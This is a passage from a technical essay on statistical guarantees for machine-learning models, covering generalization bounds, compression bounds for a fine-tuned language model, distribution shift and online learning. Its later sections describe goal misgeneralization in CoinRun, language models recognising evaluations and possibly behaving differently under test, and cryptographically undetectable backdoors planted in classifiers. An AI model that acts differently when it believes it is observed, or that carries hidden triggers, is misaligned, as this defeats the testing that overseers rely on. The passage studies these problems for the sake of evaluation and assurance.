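They then gave examples in which uniform convergence gives no useful bound, whatever class is chosen. The simplest is a linear classifier. Each input has a few coordinates that carry a signal and D coordinates of pure noise, with D much larger than n. A single pass of gradient descent produces weights that pick up the signal but also contain a copy of the noise from every training example. Suppose D = 1,000n. For a new input, the signal contributes 4 to the output in the correct direction and the noise contributes about 1 in either direction, so the classifier is almost always right. A training example's own noise contributes a further 32 in the correct direction.

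If the noise in every training example is reversed and the signal and label are kept, the signal still contributes 4 but the noise contributes −32, so the classifier gets every reversed example wrong. The reversed set is as probable a sample as the original because the noise is symmetric. Uniform convergence allows a fraction δ of all samples to be discarded as unlucky, but the same samples must be discarded for every model. Nagarajan and Kolter prove that if δ is at most 1/4, at least one model remains along with the reversed version of its training set, whichever samples are discarded. That model's population loss is nearly 0 and its loss on the reversed set is 1, so the uniform bound is close to 1. This holds even if the class contains only models that training produces and that have a tiny population loss.

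The same effect occurred in a neural network with 100,000 hidden units that learned to tell apart points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.1. When each training point was moved to the other sphere and relabeled to match, the network misclassified all of them, although its error on fresh points was small and kept falling with more training data.

Nagarajan and Kolter point out some limits of the argument. It covers bounds that limit the difference in both directions, whereas a guarantee needs only one, although they know of no existing method that is truly one-directional. It also doesn't rule out success with explicit regularisation. In the linear example, uniform convergence cannot give a good bound for the original classifier, but it can once the noise weights are set to zero, because the resulting classifier has few parameters.

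### A limit on any formula

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, trained over 10,000 image networks to compare more than 40 candidate formulas, and some of these failed badly. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) reports that each of 24 measures always predicted the wrong direction of change in at least one experimental setting.

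Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) proved in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* that no formula using only the class of models, the training set and the trained model can estimate the error rate to within less than about 1/8 for all training algorithms and all distributions. This holds when the class has VC dimension d and there are at most d/2 training examples. A rough argument shows where the 1/8 could come from. Take d equally likely inputs for which the class contains every labelling. The training set gives the labels of at most half of them. One algorithm may produce a model that labels the rest correctly, while another guesses and gets half of the rest wrong, which is at least a quarter of all inputs. The same training set and model can occur in both cases, so the formula gives the same estimate in both and is wrong by at least 1/8 in one of them.

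Knowing the algorithm can help, but Gastpar and colleagues show that if an algorithm learns certain families of functions well, no formula can bound its error accurately for every distribution. They conclude that tight bounds need assumptions about the data or the algorithm, though they acknowledge that it is debatable which published bounds their first theorem covers. The theorems concern formulas that have to be accurate everywhere, so a bound can still be informative for some models and vacuous for the rest. Compression provides such a bound.

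### Charging for description length

Before seeing the training examples, fix a code that describes each possible model h by a string of C(h) bits, such that no complete description is the beginning of another. If one fed coin tosses to a decoder, the probability that they spelled out h would be 2^(−C(h)). These are probabilities of mutually exclusive events, so

$$\sum_h 2^{-C(h)}\le 1$$

Use 2^(−C(h)) as the prior weight of h, and allow the bound for h to fail with probability δ · 2^(−C(h)). For a single fixed model, Hoeffding's inequality with this failure probability gives

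$$L(h)\le\hat L(h)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln\!\big(2^{C(h)}/\delta\big)}{2n}}$$

By the union bound, the probability that any of these inequalities fails is at most the sum of δ · 2^(−C(h)) over all models, which is at most δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, all models therefore satisfy

$$L(h)\le\hat L(h)+\sqrt{\frac{C(h)\ln 2+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

The inequality holds for all models at once, so it holds for the one that training selects, whatever the selection method. The correction for choosing among 20 checkpoints is the special case in which 20 models have equal weight. Here the number of candidates can be infinite, but a model with a long description gets a large penalty. With its 50,000 training questions, the pharmacy could keep the penalty to 5 points only if the model's description were at most 356 bits, or about 45 characters of plain text.

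The compression bound is one of a family called PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"). In this family, training produces a probability distribution Q over models, and the bound limits the average loss of a model drawn from Q. The penalty depends on how far training has moved Q from a prior distribution P fixed in advance, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence of Q from P. If Q consists of a single model h, the divergence is ln(1/P(h)), which is C(h) ln 2 for the prior used above.

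### A model with four billion parameters

*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) applies this bound to Qwen3.5-4B, an open-weight language model with four billion parameters. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes answers to a prompt, a program checks them, and training makes the answers that pass more likely. At 16 bits per parameter, a full description of the model would take 64 billion bits. But the base model existed before this training began, so the decoder can contain it without adding to the description's length, and the description needs to cover only the change to the parameters.

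Zhu and colleagues first had to deal with the randomness in how the model samples its answers. The probabilities of the answers depend on the model's parameters, so they differ between the candidates in the union bound. Zhu and colleagues therefore fix the sampling noise in advance. For every position in the answer and every token in the vocabulary, they draw a random number from the Gumbel distribution, which doesn't depend on the model. The model adds these numbers to its scores for the tokens and takes the token with the highest total. This selects each token with the same probability as ordinary sampling. The answer is now a fixed function of the prompt, the noise and the model, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to each candidate.

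Let A(h) be the expected accuracy on new prompts, and Â(h) the measured accuracy on m training prompts with s answers to each. With probability at least 1 − δ, all candidates satisfy

$$A(h)\ \ge\ \hat A(h)-\left(1+\frac{1}{\sqrt s}\right)\sqrt{\frac{C(h)\ln 2+2\ln C(h)+\ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}$$

The term 2 ln C(h) accounts for the information the decoder needs to find where the description ends. In the first bracket, the 1 accounts for the limited number of prompts, and 1/√s accounts for using s answers instead of the exact average. For s = 64 the bracket is 1.125. An evaluator who draws new answers after training could omit the Gumbel construction, because the standard Hoeffding inequality would cover the randomness of those answers, and the factor would fall to almost exactly 1.

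The mathematics data contain m = 456,285 prompts. At δ = 0.05, an update of one million 16-bit parameters has a penalty of 3.9, or 390 percentage points. The bound is vacuous once the penalty passes 100 points, which happens at about a million bits, or 65,000 such parameters. LoRA, the usual way to fine-tune a language model with limited resources, trains a pair of thin matrices alongside each frozen weight matrix. Even LoRA gave vacuous bounds for Qwen3.5-4B.

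### Shrinking the update to a kilobyte

Zhu and colleagues therefore trained two models, a teacher and a student. The teacher learned by reinforcement learning with ordinary LoRA. The teacher's size doesn't matter, because the bound includes a penalty for the size of the final model but not for the search that led to it. The student started again from the base model, with 16 trainable numbers for each of 249 weight matrices, or 3,984 in total. Each matrix's 16 numbers are the weights in a sum of fixed random patterns, and this sum determines the change to the matrix. The decoder can regenerate the patterns from a seed set in advance.

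The student learned from the teacher by distillation. It wrote its own answers, and training moved its probability for each token towards the teacher's. This provides feedback on every token, whereas reinforcement learning gives one reward for a whole answer. Training the 3,984 numbers directly by reinforcement learning led to bounds 15% lower on average.

The last step is quantisation, which rounds each trained number to one of five values. A description of the student consists of the five values (80 bits), a note of which of ten rounding schemes was used (4 bits), and the compressed list of rounded numbers. For mathematics, the description takes 7,726 bits, slightly less than a kilobyte. For programming and general knowledge, it takes less than half that, because more than 80% of the numbers round to the same value near zero.

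Zhu and colleagues measured accuracy on 4,096 randomly chosen training prompts instead of all of them to reduce computation. This sampling adds 2.2 points to the penalty. The last two columns of the table follow from their formula with δ = 0.05.

| Domain | Training prompts | Update in bits | Penalty for the update (points) | Total penalty (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 | 8.6 | 10.9 |
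| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 | 5.5 | 7.7 |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 | 6.1 | 8.3 |
| Database queries (SQL) | 2,544,390 | 7,987 | 3.7 | 6.0 |

The totals agree with the published result that the bounds lie 6 to 11 points below the students' measured accuracy. Further compression would improve the bounds only modestly, because the penalty grows with the square root of the compressed length. Cutting the mathematics update to 5,800 bits would still leave a penalty of 7.5 points, before adding the 2.2 points for the smaller sample.

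The bounds also exceed the base model's accuracy by 9 to 51 points. This is much harder than beating random guessing, and it means that the improvement from training is not just memorisation of the training prompts. The largest margin appears to be for SQL, where the base model answered only about 5% of questions correctly. Some of that improvement may come from formatting, because the checker accepts a query only inside prescribed tags.

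### What the result assumes

Zhu and colleagues note that the bounds hold only if prompts in use come from the same distribution as those in training. They also note that a four-billion-parameter model is small compared with many deployed models, and that nobody has shown that those larger models can be compressed as strongly without losing accuracy. The guarantee also covers only the quantised student, which keeps 84% to 97% of the teacher's accuracy, so it would not apply if a company deployed the teacher instead.

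The 2.5 million SQL questions concern only 16,583 databases, and the bound covers new questions about those same databases. For a company with its own database, each database counts as one independent case, just as each customer did in the pharmacy's test. With m = 16,583, the penalty for the update would be over 40 points.

A more problematic assumption is that the training prompts played no part in making the base model. The datasets are public, and several are older than Qwen3.5, which came out in February 2026, so some of the questions may well have been in its pretraining data. The base model would then contain information about the sample that is not included in the 7,726 bits. Zhu and colleagues do not list this among their limitations. The same overlap would also affect a held-out test with questions from these datasets.

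### Which model each bound covers

Several papers have computed bounds for simplified models. Dziugaite and Roy (2017) computed non-vacuous PAC-Bayes bounds for stochastic networks, whose weights are drawn at random from a distribution. Zhou and colleagues (2019) based their bounds on the length of a compressed network's description. Lotfi and colleagues (2024) applied compression to the pretraining of language models, and Finzi and colleagues (2025) applied it to language models whose size grows in proportion to their training data. Nagarajan and Kolter noted that the non-vacuous bounds in the earlier work applied only to networks that had been compressed, randomised or otherwise modified. According to Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*, the compression in Lotfi and colleagues' method makes the language model substantially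 worse.

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal build a proxy for the model without changing its weights. They replace the model's internal activity with the output of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites that activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The penalty depends on the number of ways to choose the set of features in use, perhaps 10,000 of them, instead of on billions of parameters. They then add the average difference in loss between the proxy and the original model, so that the bound also covers the original. For the small models GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2B, the bound becomes non-vacuous at about 50,000 samples. However, these samples are held-out data, and both the model and the autoencoder are fixed beforehand, so the bound is a test of a finished model with an added penalty for selecting features.

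Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, connect a simple model with the one of interest in a different way. Suppose the pharmacy trains a surrogate, a simpler model with a good compression bound. Whenever the real model gives a wrong answer, either the surrogate is wrong as well or the two disagree. Therefore

$$L(f)\le L(h)+P\big(f(x)\ne h(x)\big)$$

where f is the real model and h the surrogate. If the surrogate's error rate is at most 8% and the two disagree on at most 5% of questions, the real model's error rate is at most 13%. Estimating the disagreement takes fresh questions but no staff answers, which makes the data much cheaper. Bazinet and colleagues applied the method to image classifiers and to language models that sort product reviews into positive and negative. The guarantee covers the unmodified target, but it is always weaker than the surrogate's own,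 even when the target is the better model. If a teacher is right on many questions that its student gets wrong, these all count as disagreements and lower the teacher's guaranteed accuracy.

One can also leave the model unchanged and optimise only its prompt, in which case the description length is that of the prompt. Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, use a language model's probability for a prompt as its prior weight, so ordinary phrases have short descriptions. For detecting hate speech, their search found the prompt "Is this hate speech?", which has a description length of about 25 bits. With up to 160 examples, the bound on its error rate was 46.8%, while the measured test error was 11.2%. A long prompt optimised for accuracy alone had a description length of about 120 bits, and its bound was above 100%.

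### Why not simply hold out a test set?

Before training, Zhu and colleagues could have set aside 4,096 of their mathematics prompts, less than 1% of the total. Measuring accuracy on these would have taken no more effort than on 4,096 training prompts, and the margin would have been 1.9 points instead of 10.9. The test would also have worked for the teacher, without distillation or quantisation. Their appendix contains essentially this result for labelled prompts from another domain that played no part in training, where the description length drops out of the bound. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal also concede that a plain Hoeffding bound would be tighter than theirs.

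Holding out a test set leaves less data for training, which matters when data is scarce, but the compression penalty is also largest then. With the pharmacy's 50,000 questions, an update of 7,726 bits would add a penalty of at least 23 points. Holding out 10,000 questions gives a margin of 1.2 points but removes a fifth of the training data. For the hate-speech prompt, the bound was 34 points above the training error. A test on 160 fresh examples would have had a margin of 8.5 points at the same 90% confidence.

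A better argument for compression bounds is that they allow repeated use of the data. Each yes/no answer that developers get from a test set widens the margin as much as one more bit of description would. A compression bound depends only on the final description, so developers may consult the training data as often as they like. This is useful during a long search for a good model, but a fresh test set is still better at the end of the search if one is available.

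Gastpar and colleagues instead defend such bounds by arguing that a held-out test measures one model after the fact and gives little insight into why training worked. A good bound, in their view, would predict the results of training under many conditions and could guide the design of new methods. This is a fair reason to study such bounds, but it does not help someone decide whether to release a particular model, and the explanation applies only to the compressed model. In the SQL experiment, for example, an update of less than a kilobyte raised accuracy from about 5% to more than 50%. So little data cannot contain much knowledge of SQL, which suggests that most of the ability was already in the base model. The bound accounts for what the update added but does not explain how pretraining produced that ability.

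## Inputs unlike the training data

Held-out tests and compression bounds both rely on a model in use receiving inputs from the same distribution as its test or training data. Any difference between the distributions is called a distribution shift, such as the start of flu season at the pharmacy. A simple video game is the easiest place to see how a shift can affect a trained model's objective.

### The coin at the end of the level

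*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game CoinRun to measure how well trained agents handle new levels. A character starts at the far left of a level and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to a single coin at the far right. The coin gives the only reward. A program generates the levels and can make as many as needed. Agents that train on enough of them learn to play nearly optimally on all levels of this kind.

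Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents for 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels of a video game in which the coin was always at the end of the level. They then moved the coin to random reachable places. The agents still dodged the obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills under distribution shift but acts as if it were optimising a different objective. They distinguish it from a capability failure, in which the agent gets stuck or does nothing sensible. The written reward was not at fault, since agents received it only for collecting the coin.

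Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with a randomly placed coin. It got the coin in 59.1% of them, only slightly more often than a baseline that just moves and jumps to the right at random. The baseline got the coin in 55.5% of levels because the coin often lies in the way. Armstrong and colleagues attribute the difference to the agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the agent keeps jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it. Langosco and colleagues used a different baseline, an agent that could not see the coin. Their own agent missed the coin somewhat less often than this baseline did, so the coin may have had a little influence.

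It isn't obvious which objective the agent had learned instead, because "reach the end wall" and "move right" earn the same reward as "reach the coin" on the training levels. Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable to see which of the first two described the agent better. The agent ran straight through the wall all 114 times it reached it. But the critic, which was trained in the same run to estimate future reward, generalised differently and gave its highest estimates just in front of the wall.

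In another experiment, an agent trained to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the gem 89% of the time. Nothing in the training data determined whether the goal was defined by colour or by shape.

### Why equal training scores set no limit

Two policies that act identically on every input that can occur in training have the same training loss and the same population loss on the training distribution, whatever the loss function. On all other inputs, they can differ in any way. For example, if the coin is always at the end of the level in training, a policy that collects it there but jumps into lava whenever it is somewhere else would have a perfect training score.

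The difference in later loss is therefore limited only by the range of the loss. In CoinRun, that range is the value of one coin per level. If missing a coin added a million to the loss, the two policies could differ by a million per level and still have equal training scores. More training levels of the same kind would not help, because none of them would have a coin in the middle.

When several policies fit the training data, which one training produces depends on the inductive bias, meaning the kinds of solutions that the network and the training algorithm favour. Langosco and colleagues expect training to favour proxies that use simpler features than the intended objective or give more frequent feedback. This expectation is reasonable but not quantitative.

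### Bounds for a limited shift

A guarantee becomes possible if the shift is limited. Suppose that no case is more than W times as likely in use as in testing, where a case z is a question together with its correct answer. If the loss is never negative, then

$$L_{use}(f)=\sum_z p_{use}(z)\,\ell_f(z)\;\le\; W\sum_z p_{test}(z)\,\ell_f(z)=W\,L_{test}(f)$$

With W = 1,000, a failure rate of 0.1% in testing gives a bound of 100%, which guarantees nothing. To guarantee a rate of 0.1% in use, the pharmacy would have to show a failure rate of at most one in a million in testing. By the rule of three, this takes three million tests without a failure instead of 3,000.

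Suppose flu questions make up 1% of the pharmacy's questions in September and 20% in January, and nothing else changes. W is then 20, so a September error rate of 0.5% could rise to as much as 10% in January. The model would reach this limit if it got half of the flu questions wrong and everything else right. The pharmacy can get a tighter limit by measuring errors on flu questions separately. A test of 10,000 questions contains about 100 flu questions, and if the model answers all 100 correctly, the 95% limit on its error rate for flu is about 3%. Flu questions would then add at most 0.6 points to January's error rate. But the pharmacy has to know beforehand which kind of question will become more common.

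In CoinRun, W is infinite because a coin in the middle of a level has zero probability in training. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents on mixtures in which some levels had a randomly placed coin. With just 2% of such levels, the agents went for the coin far more reliably, and a larger share helped further. At 2%, W is 50, so a policy that misses 0.1% of the coins in the mixture can miss at most 5% when every coin is randomly placed. A policy that runs to the right and ignores the coin can also no longer get a perfect score in training. Armstrong and colleagues' baseline, which misses 44.5% of randomly placed coins, would miss about 0.9% of the coins in the mixture. The bound still doesn't guarantee that training will find a policy that seeks the coin.

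Another way to measure the shift is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one set of cases B. For losses between 0 and 1,

$$L_{use}(f)\;\le\; L_{test}(f)+\sup_B\big|P_{use}(B)-P_{test}(B)\big|$$

For the flu questions this distance is 19 points, so the bound is 19.5%, which is worse than the 10% from the density ratio. Total variation gives a better bound when some inputs are entirely new. If 2% of January's questions concern a medicine that did not exist in September, W is infinite, but the total variation is only 2 points, so the error rate can be at most 2.5%.

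In *A theory of learning from different domains*, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009) give a looser version that uses twice this distance and adds a separate term for changes in the correct answers, such as a revised dose. They point out that nobody can estimate total variation accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions. For example, two samples of free-text questions will share hardly any questions, whether or not they come from the same source.

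### The term that needs new labels

Their main result uses a weaker distance that one can estimate. It applies to a class H of yes/no classifiers. Compare how often two classifiers from H disagree in testing with how often they disagree in use, and let D be the largest such difference over all pairs. Then every classifier h in the class satisfies

$$L_{use}(h)\le L_{test}(h)+D+\lambda,\qquad \lambda=\min_{g\in H}\big[L_{test}(g)+L_{use}(g)\big]$$

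To prove the bound, let g be the classifier that attains the minimum. In use, h can be wrong only where g is wrong or where h and g disagree. They disagree at most D more often in use than in testing. In testing, they disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, which happens at a rate of at most L_test(h) + L_test(g). Adding D and g's error rate in use to this sum gives the bound.

D can be estimated without any answers, by training a classifier to tell which of the two sources a question came from. If the best classifier in a suitable class is wrong on 40% of the questions from each source, D is 1 − 0.4 − 0.4, or 20 points. Finding the best classifier is computationally intractable for most classes, and a weaker one gives too low an estimate. The estimate also needs a margin for sampling error, and this margin grows with the VC dimension of the class. Even with a VC dimension of 1,000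 and a million questions from each source, the margin in Ben-David and colleagues' theorem is 68 points at δ = 0.05. For a large network it would be far above 100 points, the maximum possible value of D.

The remaining term, λ, is the combined error of the one classifier in the class that does best on both sources together. It cannot be estimated from unlabelled questions, because it depends on the correct answers in the new domain. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) calls it the nonestimable term and notes that quantifying it usually requires at least some labelled data from that domain. With such data, however, the pharmacy could test the model directly. If the model answered all 300 of 300 test questions correctly, the 95% limit on its error rate would be 1%, with no need for D or λ. The theorem is more useful for explaining when a model can transfer to a new domain than for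 certifying that a particular model has done so.

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves that a cleverer algorithm can't, in general, remove the need for labels. In one of its examples, the inputs are evenly spaced points a small distance apart on a line. They alternate between points that occur only in training, labelled 0, and points that occur only in use, labelled 1. The classifiers split the line at a threshold, which barely separates the two sources, so D is tiny. No input changes its label between training and use. Yet the classifier that is perfect in training is wrong on nearly every input in use, and λ is close to 1. The theorems also cover the reverse case, in which λ is small and D is large. CoinRun resembles this second case, because a policy that seeks the coin does well on both kinds of level but training may not find it.

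Very little new information can sometimes improve an agent's behaviour. Armstrong and colleagues, two of whom worked for the company Aligned AI, applied a proprietary algorithm to unlabelled images from 50 of the changed CoinRun levels. The algorithm derived two candidate objectives, and a person would then pick the right one from two pictures. After further training on the chosen objective, the agent got the coin in 71.7% of levels. An agent that pursued the average of the two objectives, which required no human choice, got it in 65.4%. Both results improve on 59.1%, though even the better agent missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels.

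### Models that can recognise a test

Suppose the pharmacy's test questions are tidier than real ones, with full sentences and no typing errors. A model that answers tidy questions carefully and untidy ones carelessly will pass any number of these tests. Hoeffding's inequality still holds, but only for tidy questions. Untidy questions have zero probability in testing, so W is infinite. This can happen without any intention to deceive, because training can link careful answers to tidy questions for the same reason that it linked reward to the right-hand side of a CoinRun level.

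Current language models can often tell a test from real use, an ability known as evaluation awareness. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked them which was which. They report the AUROC, the probability that a model gives a random evaluation transcript a higher "evaluation" score than a random real one (with ties counted as half). Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROCs ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. In each of the three commercial model families, the newest model scored highest.

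These figures imply a minimum for the total variation distance. Whatever score one uses as the cut-off, the share of evaluations above it can exceed the share of real transcripts above it by at most the total variation. This limits the AUROC, and working backwards gives

$$TV\;\ge\;1-\sqrt{2\,(1-\mathrm{AUROC})}$$

An AUROC of 0.89 means that the total variation distance between the two distributions is at least 53 percentage points. Even if the model never fails in testing, the total-variation bound then allows a failure rate of 53% or more in use.

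The calculation applies only to the transcripts in the study. Li and colleagues took their real conversations from public sources, and a developer's own traffic may be easier or harder to recognise. They also found that some of the apparent awareness has little to do with testing. The identity of the model that wrote a real transcript explained 11% of the variation in its scores, and every judge rated transcripts written by Claude models as more like real use.

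Li and colleagues also cite figures from 2025. An earlier benchmark by Needham and colleagues found AUROCs of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents at work, but it used different transcripts, so the two sets of results don't show a trend. In Apollo Research's tests for scheming, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being in an evaluation in up to a third of its runs. Anthropic reported that the rate of such remarks by Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during training. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often remarked on being tested that the results would have been unreliable. It also reports that all six open-weight models it examined internally distinguish evaluation from deployment.

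A model may recognise a test and still behave as it would in real use. Li and colleagues measured only whether models can recognise a test when asked, which they treat as an upper limit on what models notice unprompted. Even that limit depends on the models answering honestly, which nobody has checked. However, Li and colleagues also cite several experiments in which changing a model's internal signals of awareness changed its safety-relevant behaviour. To rely on a statistical guarantee, a tester therefore has to show either that the test cases are indistinguishable from real ones or that the distinction doesn't affect the model's answers.

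The pharmacy could avoid the problem by grading a random sample of the answers it has already sent to customers, which necessarily come from the right distribution. But the resulting bound covers only the period the sample comes from, and any harmful answers from that period have already reached customers.

### Hidden behaviour that no efficient test finds

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that even a thorough examination of a model can't, in general, replace assumptions about its inputs. They consider a dishonest company that trains a classifier for a client and plants a backdoor in it. With a secret key, the company can change any input very slightly so that the classifier gives whatever output the company wants.

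Their first theorem covers a client who can only submit inputs and see the outputs. It assumes that secure digital signatures exist, as most internet security does. Under this assumption, the company can add a backdoor to any classifier such that no efficient algorithm without the key can find even one input on which the original and altered classifiers differ. (An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem.) A held-out test gives the same result for both classifiers, and its bound on the average error is correct for both, because backdoored inputs are too rare in the ordinary distribution to affect the average.

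The second theorem is stronger because it holds even when the client also sees all the weights and the training data. No efficient algorithm can tell a backdoored network from an honestly trained one. The theorem covers two specific training methods, both of which produce shallow networks on top of random features. The proof for one method assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve, and the proof for the other assumes that it is hard to find a planted pattern in random data. Cryptographers widely believe assumptions of this type, but nobody has proved them.

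The theorem also limits what a proof about a finished network can achieve. A network is robust if no small change to an input alters its output. A sound method could not certify a backdoored network as robust, because such a network isn't robust. If the method were also efficient and certified honestly trained networks of this kind, its results would distinguish them from backdoored ones, which the theorem rules out. For these training methods, a sound and efficient method must therefore fail to certify nearly all honestly trained networks too.

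These theorems concern a trainer who plants the behaviour on purpose and keeps a secret. They do not show that gradient descent ever produces such a mechanism unprompted, or that the accidental failures of ordinary training are hard to find. Langosco and colleagues found one such failure by moving a coin. The second theorem also does not cover transformers, though Goldwasser and colleagues regard other training methods as an open question. For ordinary models, the theorems imply only that no efficient test can rule out every hidden behaviour in every model, so a guarantee that a model has none must use some knowledge of how the model was made. A client could, for example, demand proof that the company followed the agreed training procedure with properly random numbers. Adding random noise to each input can also disable a backdoor without detecting it, provided the client knows roughly how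 large the secret changes to the input are.

### Good generalisation in practice

Large models often do well on inputs that differ from their training data, and it would be odd to ignore this. Maier and colleagues, who are pessimistic about exact optimality, accept that trained models often generalise well to new inputs with a similar underlying structure. The 12 models in Li and colleagues' study provide some recent evidence. Sorting transcripts into tests and real use is unlikely to have been a large part of anyone's training data, and all 12 did it much better than chance. (In this case good generalisation is what makes the tests less trustworthy.)

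*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a CoinRun agent that trained on levels with the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% and then went for coins in every part of the level. Coins in the other 80% had zero probability in training, so W was infinite and the density-ratio bound gave no guarantee, yet the agent did what its developers wanted. It would be risky to turn this into a rule about how much variety is enough, because when Langosco and colleagues varied the position of the goal in a maze in a similar way, the agent kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

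A record of successes like these can support a statistical guarantee only under an assumption about the shifts, such as that the tested settings are a random sample of all the settings in which the model will ever work. If a model did well in all 60 new settings sampled this way, the rule of three would put the upper 95% confidence limit on the share of settings in which it fails at 5%. In practice, researchers choose the settings, often because data for them already exist, and the next setting may involve a medicine, customer or use that did not exist when they chose.

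## A learner that is corrected as it goes

An online learner answers one question at a time, receives the correct answer, and adjusts before the next question. Its guarantee limits the total number of errors it ever makes. The limit can hold for every possible sequence of questions, in which case a distribution shift cannot invalidate it. The guarantees discussed so far apply only to a model that stays fixed after training, and each needs an assumption about the model's inputs.

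### Majority voting among candidate rules

Suppose the pharmacy's assistant has to decide whether to answer a question or refer the customer to a pharmacist. There are 2²⁰ (about a million) candidate rules for this decision, including one that is always right. After each decision, a pharmacist reveals the correct decision. The halving algorithm follows the majority of the remaining rules, then discards every rule that was wrong. *Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Compressing Monophonic Halfspaces in Graphs* (2025) credits this algorithm to Barzdin (1972) and Littlestone (1988).

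Whenever the majority is wrong, the algorithm discards at least half of the remaining rules. After m mistakes, at most 2²⁰/2^m rules are left. The algorithm never discards the right rule, so m cannot exceed 20. This strict guarantee holds even if an opponent who knows the algorithm chooses the questions. It doesn't limit when the mistakes happen or how bad they are.

For some classes of a million rules, a learner can guarantee fewer than 20 mistakes. An opponent can force mistakes by always declaring the learner's last decision wrong and choosing the next question accordingly, as long as some rule in the class fits all the declared answers. The most mistakes the opponent can force this way is the Littlestone dimension of the class. Littlestone proved that no learner can guarantee fewer mistakes and that one algorithm achieves exactly this number, according to *An Equivalence Between Private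 Classification and Online Prediction* (2020).

The Littlestone dimension can be infinite even for very simple rules. If the right rule is to refer every customer whose dose exceeds some unknown threshold, the opponent can keep asking about the middle of the range still in doubt, so there is no limit on the number of mistakes the learner can make. If the examples were instead drawn at random from a fixed distribution, a few hundred would fix the threshold well enough for an error rate of 1%, because the VC dimension of this class is only 1.

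The halving algorithm also needs perfect feedback, because a single wrong correction makes it discard the right rule for good. A gentler version, weighted majority, halves a rule's vote after each error instead of discarding it. Each mistake then removes at least a quarter of the total voting weight. A rule that contradicts the feedback m times keeps a weight of 2^(−m), so the number of mistakes M satisfies

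$$2^{-m}\le 2^{20}\left(\tfrac34\right)^M,\qquad\text{hence}\qquad M\le 2.41\,(m+20)$$

If the pharmacist gives ten wrong corrections, the algorithm contradicts the feedback at most 72 times and makes at most 82 real mistakes. If 1% of all corrections are wrong, the number of wrong corrections grows with the number of questions, and so does the bound.

The same calculation covers the case in which no rule is always right, with m as the number of mistakes the best rule makes. The natural measure is then regret, the number of extra mistakes the learner makes compared with that rule. *Model Theory and Machine Learning* (2018) reports that for a class of Littlestone dimension d, no algorithm can guarantee an expected regret below √(dT/8) over T questions. For d = 20 and a million questions, this is about 1,600 extra mistakes. The best algorithms' regret grows roughly like √T, so the regret per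 question still tends to zero, but the total no longer has a fixed limit.

### The Bayesian version

A learner that predicts probabilities has a similar guarantee. Suppose each hypothesis ν assigns a probability to every sequence of events and has a prior weight w(ν). The Bayesian prediction ξ is the weighted average of the hypotheses. If the true process μ is among them, ξ gives every sequence at least w(μ) times the probability that μ gives it, so the logarithm of μ/ξ never exceeds ln(1/w(μ)). The expected logarithm is a sum of one Kullback–Leibler divergence per round. Therefore

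$$\sum_{t}\mathbb{E}_\mu\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\mu(\cdot\,|\,x_{<t})\,\|\,\xi(\cdot\,|\,x_{<t})\big)\Big]\;\le\;\ln\frac{1}{w(\mu)}$$

where x with subscript <t stands for everything that happened before round t. The sum can run forever. With 2²⁰ equally weighted hypotheses, the limit is 20 ln 2, or 13.9. By a standard inequality (Pinsker's), a gap of ten percentage points between the two predictions uses up at least 0.02 of this total. The expected number of rounds with a gap that large is therefore at most 693, however long the learner runs.

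This is the same C ln 2 as in the compression bounds, where C is the length in bits of the truth's description. If the truth μ is missing from the hypotheses, a weaker bound holds. For any hypothesis ν in the class, the total is at most ln(1/w(ν)) plus the total divergence of μ from ν, which may grow a little in every round.

The derivation assumes that μ produces the data. A learner that acts on its predictions itself produces part of the data, and one bad action can put it in a situation that the person it learns from would never have got into. It also doesn't find out what that person would have done unless it asks.

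### Acting only where the hypotheses agree

With the million rules, the assistant could avoid all mistakes by deciding only when the remaining rules agree and asking the pharmacist otherwise. Each request may eliminate only one rule, though, so the assistant could need nearly a million requests.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, analyse a probabilistic form of this strategy. Their imitator learns to act like a demonstrator in an environment that never restarts. Earlier theory assumed repeated fresh starts, as if a learner driver got a new car after every crash. The imitator keeps a posterior weight for each hypothesis about the demonstrator, based only on actions that the demonstrator chose. In each round it does the following:

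- It forms a leading group of hypotheses. A hypothesis belongs to the group if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all more probable hypotheses, for some small number α.
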